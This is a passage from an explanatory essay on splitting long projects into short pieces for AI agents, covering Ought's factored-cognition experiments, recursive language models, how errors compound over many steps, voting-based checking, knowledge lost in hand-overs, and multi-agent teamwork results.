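The judges were good at rejecting false claims but also rejected most of the true ones. Ought chose the cut-offs after seeing the data, and two other choices lowered the accuracy of the largest trees to 59% and 55%. Wei Dai commented under Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) that the experiments did not seem very conclusive. That seems right, since Ought had shown that such trees were hard to run but had tested only small ones. It stopped the experiments at the end of 2019.

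### Language models as the workers

Language models soon took over the workers' role. In 2021 OpenAI trained GPT-3 to summarise books by summarising short sections, then summarising groups of those summaries until only one was left. A person could check each step without reading the whole book. About 5% of the model's book summaries were as good as those written by people. Many of the model's summaries read like lists of events. The researchers pointed out that the method could also drop details whose importance only becomes clear later, as in mystery novels.

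Other early experiments tested whether splitting tasks could improve a weak model's results. EleutherAI, an open research group, used splitting to help GPT-3 solve arithmetic problems that it couldn't otherwise solve. In 2019 Ought used GPT-2 to split complicated factual questions, look up the parts on Google and combine the results. This method answered about 30% of the questions correctly. When Ought asked GPT-2 to split estimation questions like the one about the frog, the model chose the same split as a person only 15% of the time.

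Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant designed around supervising each step of the reasoning, not only the final answer. In 2023 Ought's researchers looked for the steps where such systems went wrong and split or rewrote them. Accuracy at describing the placebo used in a medical trial rose from 25% to 65%. People still had to diagnose the failures and design better splits.

### Recursive language models

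By 2025, models could choose many of the splits themselves. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) studied the kind of scaffold described in the previous section, in which a model writes code to send pieces of a long text to copies of itself. The model starts with only basic facts about the text, such as its length, and its code can call thousands of copies in a loop. With more levels of recursion, those copies can split their own pieces in the same way.

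The researchers tested GPT-5 with the smaller GPT-5-mini as its helper on four kinds of task. One asked questions about large codebases, and another required combining facts from 1,000 documents. A third required labelling almost every line of a text and totalling the labels, and the fourth required comparing almost every pair of entries in a list. The scores are out of 100:

| System | Codebase | Documents | Labelling | Pairs |
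|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| GPT-5 that repeatedly summarises | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Code, but no helpers | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| One level of helpers | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| Two levels | 66.0 | 92.0 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| Three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The documents were far too long for GPT-5 to read at once, but code alone, without helpers, raised the score to 88. Most of that gain came from being able to search the text, not from splitting up the reasoning. The pairs task is better evidence for splitting, because GPT-5 alone almost completely failed even though the text was only about 32,000 tokens long, well within its limit of 272,000. With three levels of helpers it scored 76, at an average cost of $0.39 per question instead of $0.16.

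Repeated summarising didn't help at all on that task. A summary has to leave out details before it is clear which pairs will matter, much as the book summaries dropped clues. The recursive model keeps the original text and can reread it.

More splitting isn't always better. Scores on questions about codebases were slightly lower with three levels than with two, and adding one level of helpers to another model, Qwen3-Coder, lowered its score on them from 66 to 56. Some of these differences may be due to chance, since the pairs test had only 20 questions and the labelling test 50. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeated the experiments with two open models, reports that recursion could make them overthink and issue redundant calls, using far more time and tokens.

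Training can improve the splitting. Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B on 1,000 examples of a larger model using the scaffold, and its median improvement across the four tasks was 28%. This is only part of Christiano's process, because the small model learned to run the scaffold better rather than to give the same answers without it. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) makes recursion part of the model's own output. The model writes a marker that starts a separate call, and that call must return an answer before the overall computation can finish.

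### Objections to building reasoning from parts

Critics of factored cognition doubt that short stints of work can produce every kind of insight. Someone who works through a mathematics textbook builds up concepts and habits that make an exercise in the middle solvable, but a worker who opens the book at that exercise and has 15 minutes lacks them. Ought saw this as one of the hardest cases. It tentatively suggested that workers write down in great detail what the book says about each concept, for others to use, but it wasn't clear how to do this in practice.

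Christiano and colleagues also reply that the trained model, X, doesn't have to reason the way the tree does. X learns only from the final answers, so it may develop its own way of judging the whole problem. That could make even a clumsy tree good enough for training. But the tree still has to produce better answers than X can, at least some of the time. If no arrangement of short stints reaches the insight, X has no example to learn from. Expert iteration has an advantage here because its search can find a surprising move by chance and simulate what happens next.

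A worker may also be unable to judge a piece without seeing the whole. In Ought's film experiment, one claim falsely described a film's characters as high-school activists. Quotations calling them "rich kids" and "brats" seemed to support it, but the rest of the review made clear that they were immature adults. Another review described a woman's miserable day in a way that made the film sound good, although no single sentence praised it. Ought expected larger trees to help with such cases but didn't test this. Recursive models can search the original text, which should help if they detect that context is missing.

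Choosing how to split a task may be the hardest part. The frog question is easy to divide, but a researcher who knew the right ten sub-questions about an unexplained result might already have done most of the work. Supporters reply that workers can first ask how to approach the problem, or even how to choose an approach, and spend as much effort on that as they like. Models have become much better at splitting tasks since GPT-2, but simple plans, such as checking every line or every pair, mostly worked in the recursive tests. Those tests are therefore weak evidence about problems where nobody knows what to look for.

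### Whether models still need explicit splitting

Reasoning models already build long arguments from short steps, writing out thousands of them before answering. In training, reinforcement learning rewards attempts that reach a correct result. This resembles expert iteration, with an answer checker in place of the game's result. Nobody has to design a question tree, and unlike Ought's judges, the model can refer back to all its earlier steps.

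For problems that fit easily into one chain of reasoning, explicit splitting may use more computation for little benefit. Ought similarly argued in 2019 that if a system trained on whole tasks can already produce good answers, developers should use it and split tasks only to check its work. Such checking would still be useful for research, where judging a result can take almost as much expertise as producing it.

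But long reasoning doesn't fully remove the need to split tasks. GPT-5 was a reasoning model, yet it failed the pairs task without help. Newer models may manage that task alone, but larger projects will contain more material than one chain of reasoning can handle well. The *ProgramGym* results in the opening section suggest that software agents also gain from separate sessions with different jobs.

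Longer chains make splitting easier, because each worker can take on a bigger piece. Ought's players had ten minutes and could spend most of that reading. A model that can reliably do several hours of human work in one session can take a whole experiment or a substantial part of a program. For such a model to do a year's research, the research only has to divide into pieces of several hours. This requirement is much weaker than Ought's, and the failure of its ten-minute relay is little evidence of whether research can meet it.

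## How errors add up over many steps, and how checking limits them

Splitting a project into many short steps gives it many places to fail. If all n steps must succeed, and each succeeds independently with probability p, the whole project succeeds with probability pⁿ. A worker who gets 99% of steps right will complete 100 steps without an error about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

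Setting pⁿ to ½ gives the number of steps at which the worker succeeds half the time:

n = ln ½ / ln p

A worker that gets 99% of steps right has about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has the same chance of completing 693. The improvement is less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but it lets the worker complete projects ten times as long with the same chance of success. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, argue that short tests can therefore make AI progress look slower than it is. Even if gains in accuracy keep shrinking, the length of task a model can complete may still grow exponentially.

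### A constant rate of failure

Real tasks don't come in equal steps, so Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, used human working time instead. In his model, an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of that time. The chance of success then halves each time the task gets longer by the agent's 50% horizon, T₅₀, just as a radioactive sample halves with every half-life:

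S(t) = 2^(−t/T₅₀)

To find the horizon for another success rate q, set S(t) to q and solve for t:

T_q = T₅₀ × ln q / ln ½

The task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is 0.32 of its 50% horizon, and for 99% it is about one seventieth. An agent with a two-hour horizon would succeed at 80% of 39-minute tasks, but it would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of less than two minutes. The model also explains why an agent that can do one day's work may fail at two. If it has a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work, it has only a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

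Ord found that this curve fits METR's 2025 data about as well as METR's own logistic curve, although it has one adjustable number instead of two. He compared them without a statistical test. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, the curve predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, while METR measured 15 minutes. The curve predicts a threefold gap between the two horizons, but METR usually finds a four- to sixfold gap.

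The model fits people worse. They succeeded at about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half. Twelve hours is eight of these half-lives, so the model predicts a success rate of 0.4% (not 6.25%, as Ord writes), but the actual rate was above 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their mistakes. The data also combine people of different ability, which would flatten the curve even if each person failed at a constant rate.

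Hamilton (2026) added a second number, k, that lets the failure rate change over time:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/T₅₀)^k)

If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, as in Ord's model, and if k is below 1, the rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, at 0.6 to 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates convinced Ord that his constant rate was probably wrong, as he wrote in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

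The change matters most for tasks much longer or shorter than the horizon. With k at 0.6, an agent has a 6% chance of completing a task ten times as long as its 50% horizon, instead of 0.1%. But its 99% horizon is over a thousand times shorter than its 50% horizon, or about six seconds if the 50% horizon is two hours. METR's logistic curve fits the data slightly better than Hamilton's and gives 99% horizons about 20 times longer. Ord concluded that nobody really knows how long 99% horizons are.

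It is also doubtful that agents become more reliable as they work. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of an easy task and a 10% chance of getting through each hour of a hard one. If half of all tasks are hard, it succeeds at 50% of one-hour tasks and 41% of two-hour tasks, whereas a constant 50% chance per hour would give 25% for two-hour tasks. The success curve flattens because nearly all the remaining successes are on easy tasks, even though the failure rate within each task stays constant. Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the failure rate could even rise within every task and still produce curves like Hamilton's.

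Repeated attempts at the same task can help separate these explanations, because they show how much tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao used METR's repeated runs this way and found no evidence that failure rates fall during a task. For several of the best models, they seemed to rise. But the analysis assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, which may be false.

### What happens inside a long task

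Zhao tested a version of this assumption on chains of simple arithmetic. At each step, the model Qwen3-8B had to multiply the previous result by one number from a list and add another. It got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but only in 573 when the same steps were the first half of a 48-step chain. Most of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens.

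Zhao then gave the model the correct result of step 24 and asked for the remaining 24 steps as a new task. The error rate fell back to about that of a short chain. Splitting can therefore raise p, an effect the simple formula leaves out, but only if somebody can supply a correct result to start from.

Sinha and colleagues studied a similar task in more detail. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to five-letter words. In each turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no outside knowledge or planning. Most models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best model tested, Qwen3-32B, made an error within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

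Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Models made more errors when their record contained more. Very large models were nearly perfect at turn 100 if the record was clean, but their accuracy still fell when it contained errors. A likely reason is that language models learn to continue a text in the way it has been going, and a text full of mistakes will probably contain more.

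Models that reason before answering didn't have this problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Removing old turns from the record helped the other models, but asking them to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem.

Without reasoning, even the biggest models failed at more than six additions in one turn. With reasoning, the leading models of 2025 could do many more. GPT-5 could do 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors are independent, GPT-5's result means about one error in 10,000 steps. But adding numbers is much more uniform than real work, where one step may be a hundred times harder than the next.

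### What checking can do

So far, any error has ruined the whole task. Now suppose that a check after each step catches and repairs 95% of errors. An error rate of 1% per step falls to 0.05%, and the chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 61%. The table shows the effect of other checks on the same worker:

| Errors caught and repaired | Errors left per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps completed half the time |
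|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 37% | 693 |
| 95% | 0.05% | 61% | 1,386 |
| 99% | 0.01% | 90% | 6,931 |
| 99.9% | 0.001% | 99% | 69,314 |

The horizon depends on the share of errors that get past the check. Catching 99% of errors instead of 95% cuts that share from 5% to 1%, which makes the horizon five times as long.

An agent may also repair an error many steps after making it. Suppose it has a 1% chance of breaking something at each step and, while something is broken, a 20% chance per step of finding and fixing it. Over a long project, the probability that the work is in good order at any given moment settles at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.01), or about 95%. That probability is the same after a thousand steps as after a million, so the agent has no time horizon in the usual sense. Kwa and colleagues likewise note that a future general AI could technically have an infinite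 time horizon.

This only works if the agent can eventually notice and repair every kind of error. Otherwise, even an agent that recovers well is limited by the rare errors it can't repair. If one error in a thousand is permanent, the agent ruins the project about once in 100,000 steps, and its horizon is back to about 69,000 steps.

Better recovery from errors could make horizons grow faster than exponentially. If developers raised the share of errors caught by two percentage points a year, from 90% to 98% over four years, the horizon of the worker in the table would rise from 693 steps to 866, 1,155, 1,733 and then 3,466. Its yearly growth would increase from 25% to 100%, and a fifth such improvement would catch every error and remove the limit. But progress may not come in equal steps. If developers instead halved the share of missed errors every year, the horizon would double every year,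 which is ordinary exponential growth.

AI Futures Project expects faster-than-exponential growth for a related reason. It thinks a model needs more new skills to go from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to tasks of a hundred thousand years. By the time an agent can manage a year-long project, it must already know how to notice that a plan has failed and make a new one, and these skills apply to tasks of any length.

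Some evidence suggests that models have become better at recovering from mistakes. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed attempts by a late-2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a reasoning model from 2024. GPT-4 failed 12 times because it kept repeating an action that didn't work, and o1 only twice. However, o1 gave up too early 16 times, and GPT-4 only 8. The samples are small, and o1's failures were on harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones.

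At first, the trend gave little support to faster-than-exponential growth. For models released up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a definite date. Growth has sped up since then, as an earlier section described. The speedup could be an early effect of better recovery from errors, but a one-time gain from more reinforcement learning would look the same for a while.

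### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) is the most extreme test of splitting and checking. It uses the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, this takes 1,048,575 moves. Models that tried to write out the whole solution in one go usually failed beyond five or six disks.

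Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call of a small model, GPT-4.1-mini. Each call received the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and had to return the next move and the new position. The model got about one move in a thousand wrong, so without checking it would have made about a thousand errors.

They checked each move by voting. The system asked for the same move again and again until one answer had k more votes than any other. With k = 3, three identical answers in a row settled the matter, but if one of the first four disagreed, the leading answer needed four votes to one. If p is the chance that a vote is right and all wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

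pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

When one vote in a thousand is wrong, k = 3 reduces the error rate per move to about one in a billion, which gives a 99.9% chance of getting all million moves right. The system got them all right. Longer tasks need a larger k, but k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the total number of votes rises slightly faster than the length of the task.

The formula assumes that errors in different votes are independent. This was mostly true, but on a few moves the model was wrong unusually often, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. The system also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in these cases. This reduced the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

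Voting works best when the pieces are very small. Two workers who each write a hundred moves will rarely produce the same list unless both are perfect, so the work needed to reach agreement grows exponentially with the number of moves per worker. In this puzzle, a single move also requires almost no context, because the current position contains everything relevant about the earlier moves.

The main objection is that few important tasks are like this. The researchers knew in advance how to split the puzzle, and they gave every worker a strategy that solves it. Each move has one right answer, which a worker can find without knowing anything about the rest of the project, and the system can compare votes by checking whether they are identical. Two engineers asked for the next part of a program would write different code, and both versions might be good. Meyerson and colleagues accept much of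 this, describing their experiment as a test of execution, not insight, and leaving open whether there are important problems that can't be split this finely. They also had agents choose their own splits for multiplying large numbers, with promising early results, but that problem also has a known method.

Voting can fail even when the split is known. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried a similar method on Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of n pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Most moves were easy for their models, but on a few the models were wrong more than half the time. Voting lowers accuracy on such moves. If a model is right 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer the rest of the time, voting with k = 3 picks the right answer only 23% of the time. With voting on single moves, o4-mini solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces on each side and none with 13.

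Pushkin and Abbé did better by giving each worker a slightly larger piece of the task. When votes on a move disagreed, the model had to plan the next eight moves, which could expose a mistake that didn't show in a single move. Plans starting from the previous position also counted as votes. This way, o4-mini solved 76% of the puzzles with 13 pieces on each side. But the system only looked ahead when votes disagreed, so it would still miss an error that every worker made. Different models had trouble with different moves, so mixing models might catch some of these errors, though Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this.

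### Errors that every piece shares

Some mistakes affect every piece of a task, and checking each piece separately will not reveal them. The strategy in the million-step experiment works only for an even number of disks. With 21 disks, workers who followed it perfectly would make about two million legal moves, agree on every one, and build the tower on the wrong peg. Trying the strategy on three disks would expose the problem in seven moves, but a worker who sees only one move has no reason to try it.

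In a research project, a shared mistake might be a misunderstanding of the question, a biased data set or a measurement that doesn't capture what the researchers care about. Suppose a project depends on ten decisions that could go wrong in these ways, and a model gets each one right 95% of the time. The project then has about a 60% chance of success, even if every later step is perfect. Voting may not help much, since copies of one model are likely to vote for the same wrong plan.

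Planning also seems to have improved less than recovery from failed actions. In the transcripts that Kwa and colleagues read, poor planning or choice of tools caused 4 of GPT-4's failures and 6 of o1's, though again o1 was failing at harder tasks. Automatic checks miss other problems too. For example, a program can pass its test suite and still not do what its users need. METR reports that agents' scores drop substantially when graders judge the work as a whole instead of using automatic scoring.

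A reviewer who knows the goal can catch some of these mistakes by looking at the whole plan or trying it on a small case. Doing this early helps, because a million correct steps towards the wrong goal may all have to be redone.

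## What is lost when work is handed from one worker to the next

Checking can catch mistakes in a half-finished project, but someone who takes it over also needs to know what the earlier workers learned, such as which designs failed and why. Each hand-over takes time and loses some of this knowledge. AI that can only do short tasks will stall on long projects if the lost time and knowledge grow quickly with the size of the project, but it may be able to do projects of almost any length if they stay small.

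### Whether longer projects split more easily

Cotra set out the optimistic case in 2026 on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. She thinks a one-hour task, such as fixing a failing test, is nearly impossible to divide between people. If one person reads the error message and another changes a line of code, neither knows enough to decide what to do next. An eight-hour task, such as writing a simple browser game, has parts, but they keep affecting each other. The game logic depends on how the graphics work, for example, so it is probably fastest for one person to write the whole game in a day.

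By contrast, a team can split a month-long task such as building an online shop by writing a design document, then giving the checkout to one person and the inventory panel to another. Projects that take years of labour nearly always have milestones and several people working in parallel. Cotra compares them to a primary-school maths test with a hundred questions, which is a hundred separate tasks of thirty seconds each.

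If this is true of all large projects, AI agents that can consistently do 80-hour tasks should be able to make steady progress on a project of any size. Manager agents could spend their working week dividing the current goal into pieces for other agents to do. With good records, no single agent would have to understand the whole project. One reader of Redwood Research's blog guessed, without much confidence, that most tasks can be split into pieces of only eight hours.

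"Consistently" is a demanding condition, though. METR warns that a 50% time horizon of a given length does not mean people can delegate all shorter tasks, because some are only worth automating at a success rate of 98% or more. A model's 50% horizon is usually about four to six times its 80% horizon, so even to succeed 80% of the time on 80-hour tasks, it would need a 50% horizon of about 320 to 480 hours.

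Cotra herself doubted that the extreme version would fully work. People do better work when they have a feel for the whole project, and a list of tickets captures only part of that. Splitting a six-month project cleanly enough for people without this feel might itself take two months, or about 320 working hours, so agents limited to 80-hour tasks would have to split the planning too. But agents are cheap and can write far more documentation than a human team would tolerate, and Cotra thought this might be enough for many software projects.

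Her colleague Tom proposed measuring a task's difficulty by its team time instead of its solo time. The two have been almost the same for METR's tasks, which mostly take less than 20 hours, but they can differ greatly for larger projects. Suppose a project has ten pieces of 80 hours each, plus 200 hours of planning and assembly that one person has to do. Its solo time is 1,000 hours, but its team time is 280 because ten people can do the pieces at the same time. A larger project with a hundred such pieces and 400 hours of planning and assembly has a solo time of 8,400 hours but a team time of only 480.

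If AI ability follows team time, a model that advances from the first project to the second has improved less than twofold, while its solo-time horizon has grown more than eightfold. Solo-time horizons could therefore start growing faster than exponentially even if models don't get any better at recovering from errors.

### Newman's two projects

Steve Newman, a software engineer who helped create Google Docs, argues in Second Thoughts' *A Project Is Not a Bundle of Tasks* that splitting a project loses much of what people learn by working on it. Someone who writes one part of a program may discover how the older code behaves, or find an easy way to test it. They may also notice a small detail that, together with twenty others, eventually makes them rethink the whole design. If a separate agent writes that part and then loses its memory, the next agent gets the code without what the first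 one learned.

Newman compares two projects he worked on. In 2005, he and two friends built the first version of Writely, which later became Google Docs, in four months, or about one person-year of work. Some of the work was difficult, such as keeping a document consistent while several people edited it. But the three could hold the whole system in their heads, and they dealt with problems as they came up.

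In 2011 Newman founded Scalyr, whose software searched the logs of complex web applications to find faults. A team that grew to dozens of engineers spent ten years on it, or about 100 person-years. They had thousands of servers and couldn't fix every problem separately, so somebody had to look through a month of fault reports and find one change that would prevent a category of faults. The engineers also had to find subtle causes of slow searches, which meant knowing which few measurements were worth recording.

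Halfway through, Scalyr's largest customer left and new ones were hard to find. After months of discussion, the team decided that its main advantage was processing large amounts of data quickly and cheaply. That ability had been a minor detail of the original plan. The team then spent several years building on it, in steps small enough for the engineers to manage.

Newman says he couldn't have done this in 2005. He learned how on large projects at Google and Scalyr, and he expects AI that has mastered one-year projects to find larger ones difficult for the same reason. His expectation contradicts the AI Futures Project's view that an agent able to manage a year-long project already has most of the skills for longer ones. Because of that expectation, Newman also predicted that automated software engineering would arrive later than many forecasters do.

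His evidence is one engineer's experience of two projects, which differed in more than length. Scalyr had paying customers and a huge system to keep running, while the first version of Writely was a prototype. Most of Scalyr's engineers joined after it started, so newcomers must have been able to do much of the work. The example suggests that a large project needs a few people who have worked on it for a long time, but it is weaker evidence that everyone on the project needs that experience.

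### A relay of newcomers

The decomposed time horizon measures how much a project depends on such experience. The idea comes from a comment on a 2026 post by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research about AI completing software projects that would take people months or years. The commenter guessed that a relay of people, with no limit on their number, could complete the projects in the post in stints of a few days or a week each.

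A relay works well for software projects that are easy to check, such as gotree, because each newcomer can fix one failing test. It also works well for finding security flaws, since people can search in different places and then concentrate on the best leads. The commenter expected a large team working this way to write messy code and make many mistakes in anything the tests didn't cover. AI-written programs seemed to have roughly the same faults.

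Greenblatt mostly agreed, but he proposed the limit of about 100 times normal labour because he was interested in what AI could do for 1% to 100% of the cost of human work, not at any cost. An AI would have a decomposed horizon of one week if it had a 50% chance of matching a relay of one-week stints within that limit.

He also thought a one-week decomposed horizon would matter much more than an ordinary one-week horizon, because the AI could contribute to any project that such a relay could do, perhaps including much of AI research. The commenter agreed that AI with short horizons could have large effects, but expected it to be weak at learning on the job and to need close human involvement for longer.

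A simple model illustrates how much extra labour a relay needs. Suppose one person could do a project in T hours. In the relay, each stint lasts h hours, and the worker spends the first c hours reading about the project. Each stint then adds h − c hours of progress, and the total labour is

L = T · h / (h − c)

For a project of 160 hours, with two hours of reading per stint, this gives:

| Length of stint | Number of stints | Total labour | Multiple of solo time |
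|---|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 4.2 | 168 hours | 1.05 |
| 8 hours | 27 | 213 hours | 1.3 |
| 4 hours | 80 | 320 hours | 2 |
| 2.5 hours | 320 | 800 hours | 5 |
| 2.1 hours | 1,600 | 3,360 hours | 21 |

The relay is fairly efficient until the stints are almost as short as the reading time. With two-hour stints, workers spend all their time reading and the project never finishes. Under Greenblatt's limit of 100 times normal labour, stints can be as short as about two hours and one minute, so in this model the decomposed horizon is almost the same as the reading time.

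The reading time may also grow with the project. If a newcomer needs one hour of reading for every 100 hours of work already done, a relay of eight-hour stints will stall after 800 hours of progress. With 40-hour stints, it will stall after 4,000 hours, or about two person-years. Longer stints only delay the problem, but dividing the project well can prevent it, because newcomers then need to read only about their own part.

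A given amount of background reading matters less on a longer task. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as METR's maintainers, but they were working on individual issues, where a few hours of reading can easily be most of the job. On a month-long task, even a month of reading would only double the time.

In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Fred Brooks argued that adding people to a late software project makes it later, because the newcomers need training and everyone has more people to talk to. A group of n people contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs who may need to communicate, so five people form 10 pairs and fifty form 1,225 (*Brooks' Singularity*, 2006).

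David Parnas proposed in 1972 that each part of a program should hide a design decision that was likely to change, so that people working on other parts wouldn't need to know about it. Ten years earlier, Herbert Simon had described "nearly decomposable" systems, in which there is much more interaction within each part than between parts. Cotra's online shop is a good example, because the checkout depends only a little on the inventory panel. Newman's examples are harder to split. A slow search at Scalyr, for instance, could be caused by any part of the system.

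### What a short note leaves out

Some knowledge may never get into the notes, a loss the model leaves out because it counts only the time spent reading them. *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured this loss in 56 small text games with hidden rules. In one, the screen shows two dials, two buttons and four lamps. It doesn't explain that two of the lamps show how to set the dials, or that one of the buttons starts a timed operation that the player has to complete within a few moves.

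The rules of every game fit into 300 characters. The weakest model in the study reached the goal in 95.8% of attempts when it had a note stating the rules, compared with 0.6% without one. The starting position changed with each attempt, so only knowledge of the rules helped with later attempts.

Liu compared a single agent that made eight attempts and remembered them all with a relay of eight agents. Each agent in the relay made one attempt, then wrote a note of up to 300 characters for the next one. All six models learned less in the relay. After eight attempts, the relay had progressed about as far as the single agent had after four. Depending on the model, the relay lost 19% to 48% of what the single agent gained from its memory.

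Two other relays helped to explain the loss. In one, each new agent received the full record of all earlier attempts, and the relay did as well as the single agent, so replacing the worker did not in itself cause the loss. In the other, agents still played from a 300-character note, but whoever wrote the note could read the full record. On the games with the largest losses, this recovered 70% to 82% of the loss in the stronger models, so most of the loss came from writing each summary from the previous summary.

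Useful details are lost in handoffs because some rules only become clear after several attempts. An agent that has seen one attempt will guess why it failed and leave out details that seem irrelevant, so later agents can't combine them with what they learn. The model gpt-6.1-sol included 24% of the facts about a game in its ordinary notes, but 47% when it could read the full record. Asking for evidence or a structured list of open questions made little difference. Longer notes helped because they had room for raw observations.

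Better models didn't eliminate the loss either. Handoffs didn't hurt a model's performance on games it could learn in two attempts or on games it couldn't learn at all, but they did hurt it on games in between. A stronger model will therefore show the same loss on harder games. This supports Newman's concern about losing small observations that only make sense together, at least when the notes are very short.

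People may lose less than AI systems do when they hand work to one another. Liu cites a 2021 experiment in which Tessler and colleagues arranged people in chains of eight to learn new video games. Each person had two lives, then wrote a message to the next player. The chains improved about as fast as individuals with unlimited lives. But the games and messages differed from those in the AI relays, so the results aren't directly comparable.

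Software agents can also inspect the code their predecessors leave behind. KC and Budathoki (2026), in *Handoff Debt*, interrupted an agent while it was working on coding problems that would take a person 15 minutes to four hours. Another agent then took over the unfinished code, sometimes with notes or a complete log of what the first had done. When both agents used the model Qwen3.6-27B, the results were:

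| What the new agent received | Median actions and tool results | Median tokens read | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 99 | 1.63 million | 46.4% |
| Code and full log | 41 | 0.81 million | 52.5% |
| Code and free-form notes | 53 | 0.60 million | 51.4% |
| Code and notes with fixed headings | 55 | 0.66 million | 50.8% |

The notes added fewer than 3,000 characters to a typical opening prompt but nearly halved the work. They had little effect on whether Qwen solved the problem, and that effect may be due to chance. The solve rate of another model, Devstral, rose more, from 34.3% with only the code to 49.2% with the full log.

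In 61 of the 181 hand-overs behind these figures, the code was already correct and the new agent only had to avoid breaking it. Agents given only the code succeeded in 14% to 24% of the 110 cases where they had to finish the job, depending on the model. The best form of hand-over raised this to between 24% and 28%. Information about earlier work was especially useful after a failed fix, because the code alone doesn't show what the first agent tested or what went wrong.

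An agent that inherits code can rerun a test to recover what the notes leave out, so it mostly loses time. Research may be closer to Liu's games when the missing knowledge comes from comparing many failed experiments. Repeating them could take months, and a new researcher might not know which ones to repeat.

### When agents work as a team

Relays do the pieces one after another, but much of the benefit of splitting comes from doing them at the same time. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks. They used models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and gave each team the same total computing budget as the single agent. The table shows how the teams' average scores compared with the single agent's:

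| Task | Best kind of team | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

In the financial tasks, team members could search different sources in parallel, while a single agent had to search them one by one. In Minecraft, a single agent made a stone wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone and crafting the wall. One team had one agent look up the recipe, had another check an inventory that everyone could already see, and left the crafting to a third. The team spent much of its budget on messages.

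Teams might have done better with larger budgets, and the software and command-line tests used only 20 tasks each. The tasks were also short enough for one agent to attempt alone. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could do more than about 45% of the tasks. As models improve, teams may therefore become less useful on tasks of this size, but this finding is weak evidence about projects too large for one agent.

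Splitting can do even more damage when agents work on the same code. In Khatua, Zhu and colleagues' *CooperBench* (2026), two agents had to add different features to a program. Agents using GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent that added both features. The paired agents could message each other, which reduced conflicts between their edits but didn't raise their success rate. Some messages came too late to matter, and agents broke promises about what they would change.

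More detailed instructions don't necessarily solve this. In *The Specification Gap* (2026), two agents scored 25 to 30 percentage points below a single agent even when the instructions named the data structures to use.

Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases*, compared working in parallel with handing over. They wrote pairs of requests for changes to the same program. Some pairs required conflicting edits to the same code, and others required two pieces of code to work together. This is how often Claude Opus 4.8 satisfied both requests:

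| Arrangement | Conflicting edits | Connected pieces |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does both | 62% | 86% |
| A manager gives each request to a separate agent | 58% | 77% |
| One agent, then another | 54% | 77% |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% |
| Two at once, coordinating through a shared file | 22% | 71% |
| Two at once, exchanging messages and knowing both requests | 56% | 83% |

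Handing work over cost about the same as working in parallel and was far more successful. Across six other set-ups, using three open models, two agents working in turn did about as well as a single agent. Agents did worst when they didn't know what the other was trying to do, and telling them both requests restored most of the lost performance. This is encouraging for Cotra's manager agents, although the open models did worse with a manager than alone. The researchers chose requests that would clash if agents worked separately, so these results probably exaggerate how much performance is usually lost by working in parallel.

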